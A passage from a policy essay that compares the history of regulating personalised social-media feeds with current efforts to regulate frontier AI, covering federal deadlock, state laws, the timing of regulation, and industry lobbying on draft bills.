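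Congress has stayed deadlocked on personalised feeds, and the only American limits now in force came from states. If Congress had overridden state laws in 2019 on the understanding that a federal rule would follow, users would have had neither state nor federal protection. A three-year override carries less risk than a ten-year one, but three years is less than half the time that John Thune's opt-out bill has been pending. States also make mistakes. Courts blocked most of what Florida, Texas and Virginia enacted on feeds, but each failure affected only one state.

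### Does regulation have to come early?

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma of when to regulate a technology. While it is young, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate it sensibly. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on it and change is expensive.

In September 2026, Schiff applied the lesson to AI in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves: "We failed on social media (and still are)." The companies' entrenchment did not make regulation impossible. Facebook already had more than two billion monthly users in 2018, when the proposals began, and the European Union and California later imposed rules on these companies.

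Entrenchment had more effect on what the rules required. Lawmakers in Brussels accepted a new setting that users could ignore and rejected a default that would have changed the product for everyone. The experiment on X suggests another drawback of waiting, since leaving the personalised feed did not undo its effects. Bluesky could easily offer outside feeds because its developers planned for them, whereas Facebook would have to rebuild its business to allow them.

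Early rules can fail to anticipate later technology, however, and Section 230 is the obvious example. Congress wrote it in 1996 with message boards in mind, two years before Google was founded. Its defenders have a good case that it made small services possible. But companies later used it to defend ranking systems that Congress had not imagined. Since then Congress has managed to change it only once, which shows that early rules, like industries, can become entrenched.

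The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If lawmakers had finished a year sooner, the act would have had little to do with the models that now worry people most.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over the same trade-off. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do. The disclosures SB 53 requires could provide some of that evidence, so a light early rule can be a reasonable first step if legislators revisit it, though they seldom did so for feeds.

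### Waiting for a crisis

A crisis can speed up legislation, though in Congress it has mostly produced bills rather than laws. The Malicious Algorithms Act was introduced ten days after Frances Haugen's Senate testimony and died in a subcommittee. After the Hugging Face break-in, a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models appeared within the month (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By October the Energy and Commerce Committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, supported a kill switch. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

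The British case went differently because a bill was already before Parliament when the coroner reported on Molly Russell's death. Campaigners could ask for it to be strengthened, and it became law 13 months after the report. The American AI bills may benefit similarly if their sponsors reintroduce them in January, because a detailed text would already exist when the next incident occurs.

When Congress is ready to legislate, it can also pass a weak law that ends the debate. In October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Democrats feared that Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing after the midterm elections. One possible bill, which Thune was reportedly writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was far from agreement at the time.

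### What companies supported and what they asked for

Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in a 2019 newspaper article, and in 2021 Facebook ran advertisements asking Congress to update them. In the same years NetChoice, a trade group Facebook belonged to, opposed most of the bills that would have done so. Meta reportedly offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act in return for immunity, which suggests it wanted a new law to protect it from liability.

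AI companies have followed a similar path, with more detailed proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level, and in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws. In June 2026 it published a plan for federal regulation that included assessments of frontier models and liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the plan stated liability only as "a single principle", although liability would give the other duties consequences. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI had in mind.

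Anthropic had backed SB 53, so its draft bill surprised people when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had made publicly since June.

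The word "imminent" matters a lot because a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen might contribute to an attack two years after its release, and a developer could argue that nothing was imminent on release day. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

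In both periods companies supported regulation in general and then bargained over how much it would bind them, but the AI industry is more divided. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has opposed candidates who favour strict state rules, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. Legislators can therefore find a large company to support almost any position on AI, which they could rarely do when the subject was feeds.

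### Lessons that rest on one case

Several of these lessons are each based on a single case. Only one company, Meta, has accepted broad changes to its product in a settlement with the states. Most early laws do not become as hard to amend as Section 230. The finding that a late switch does little comes from one experiment on one platform, and the idea that a crisis helps a bill already under debate rests here on Molly Russell's case. The pattern of federal deadlock and state action is much better established, because it held for several kinds of bill over four Congresses.

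AI also differs from feeds in ways that could break the pattern, including how fast it improves. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the tasks would become about 25 times longer in the 2.7 years between the European Commission's draft and the first feeds without profiling. Most of the SAFE draft's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, long enough for a sixfold increase. Task length doesn't measure danger, but a rule could easily take effect two generations of models after the one it was written for.

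National security is another difference between frontier AI and recommender systems. Bullock dates a marked change in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Recommender systems never gave a president who disliked regulation a comparable reason to support it. But national security concerns could also push oversight into classified channels, where courts and researchers can't follow it.

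The possible scale of the harm matters most in deciding when to regulate frontier AI. With feeds, legislators could watch one state's law fail and write a better one, and juries could assign blame after the injury. That approach assumes there is time to learn from the first serious accident. This is true for most harms a chatbot might do to a user, but it may not be true for a pathogen made with AI's help.
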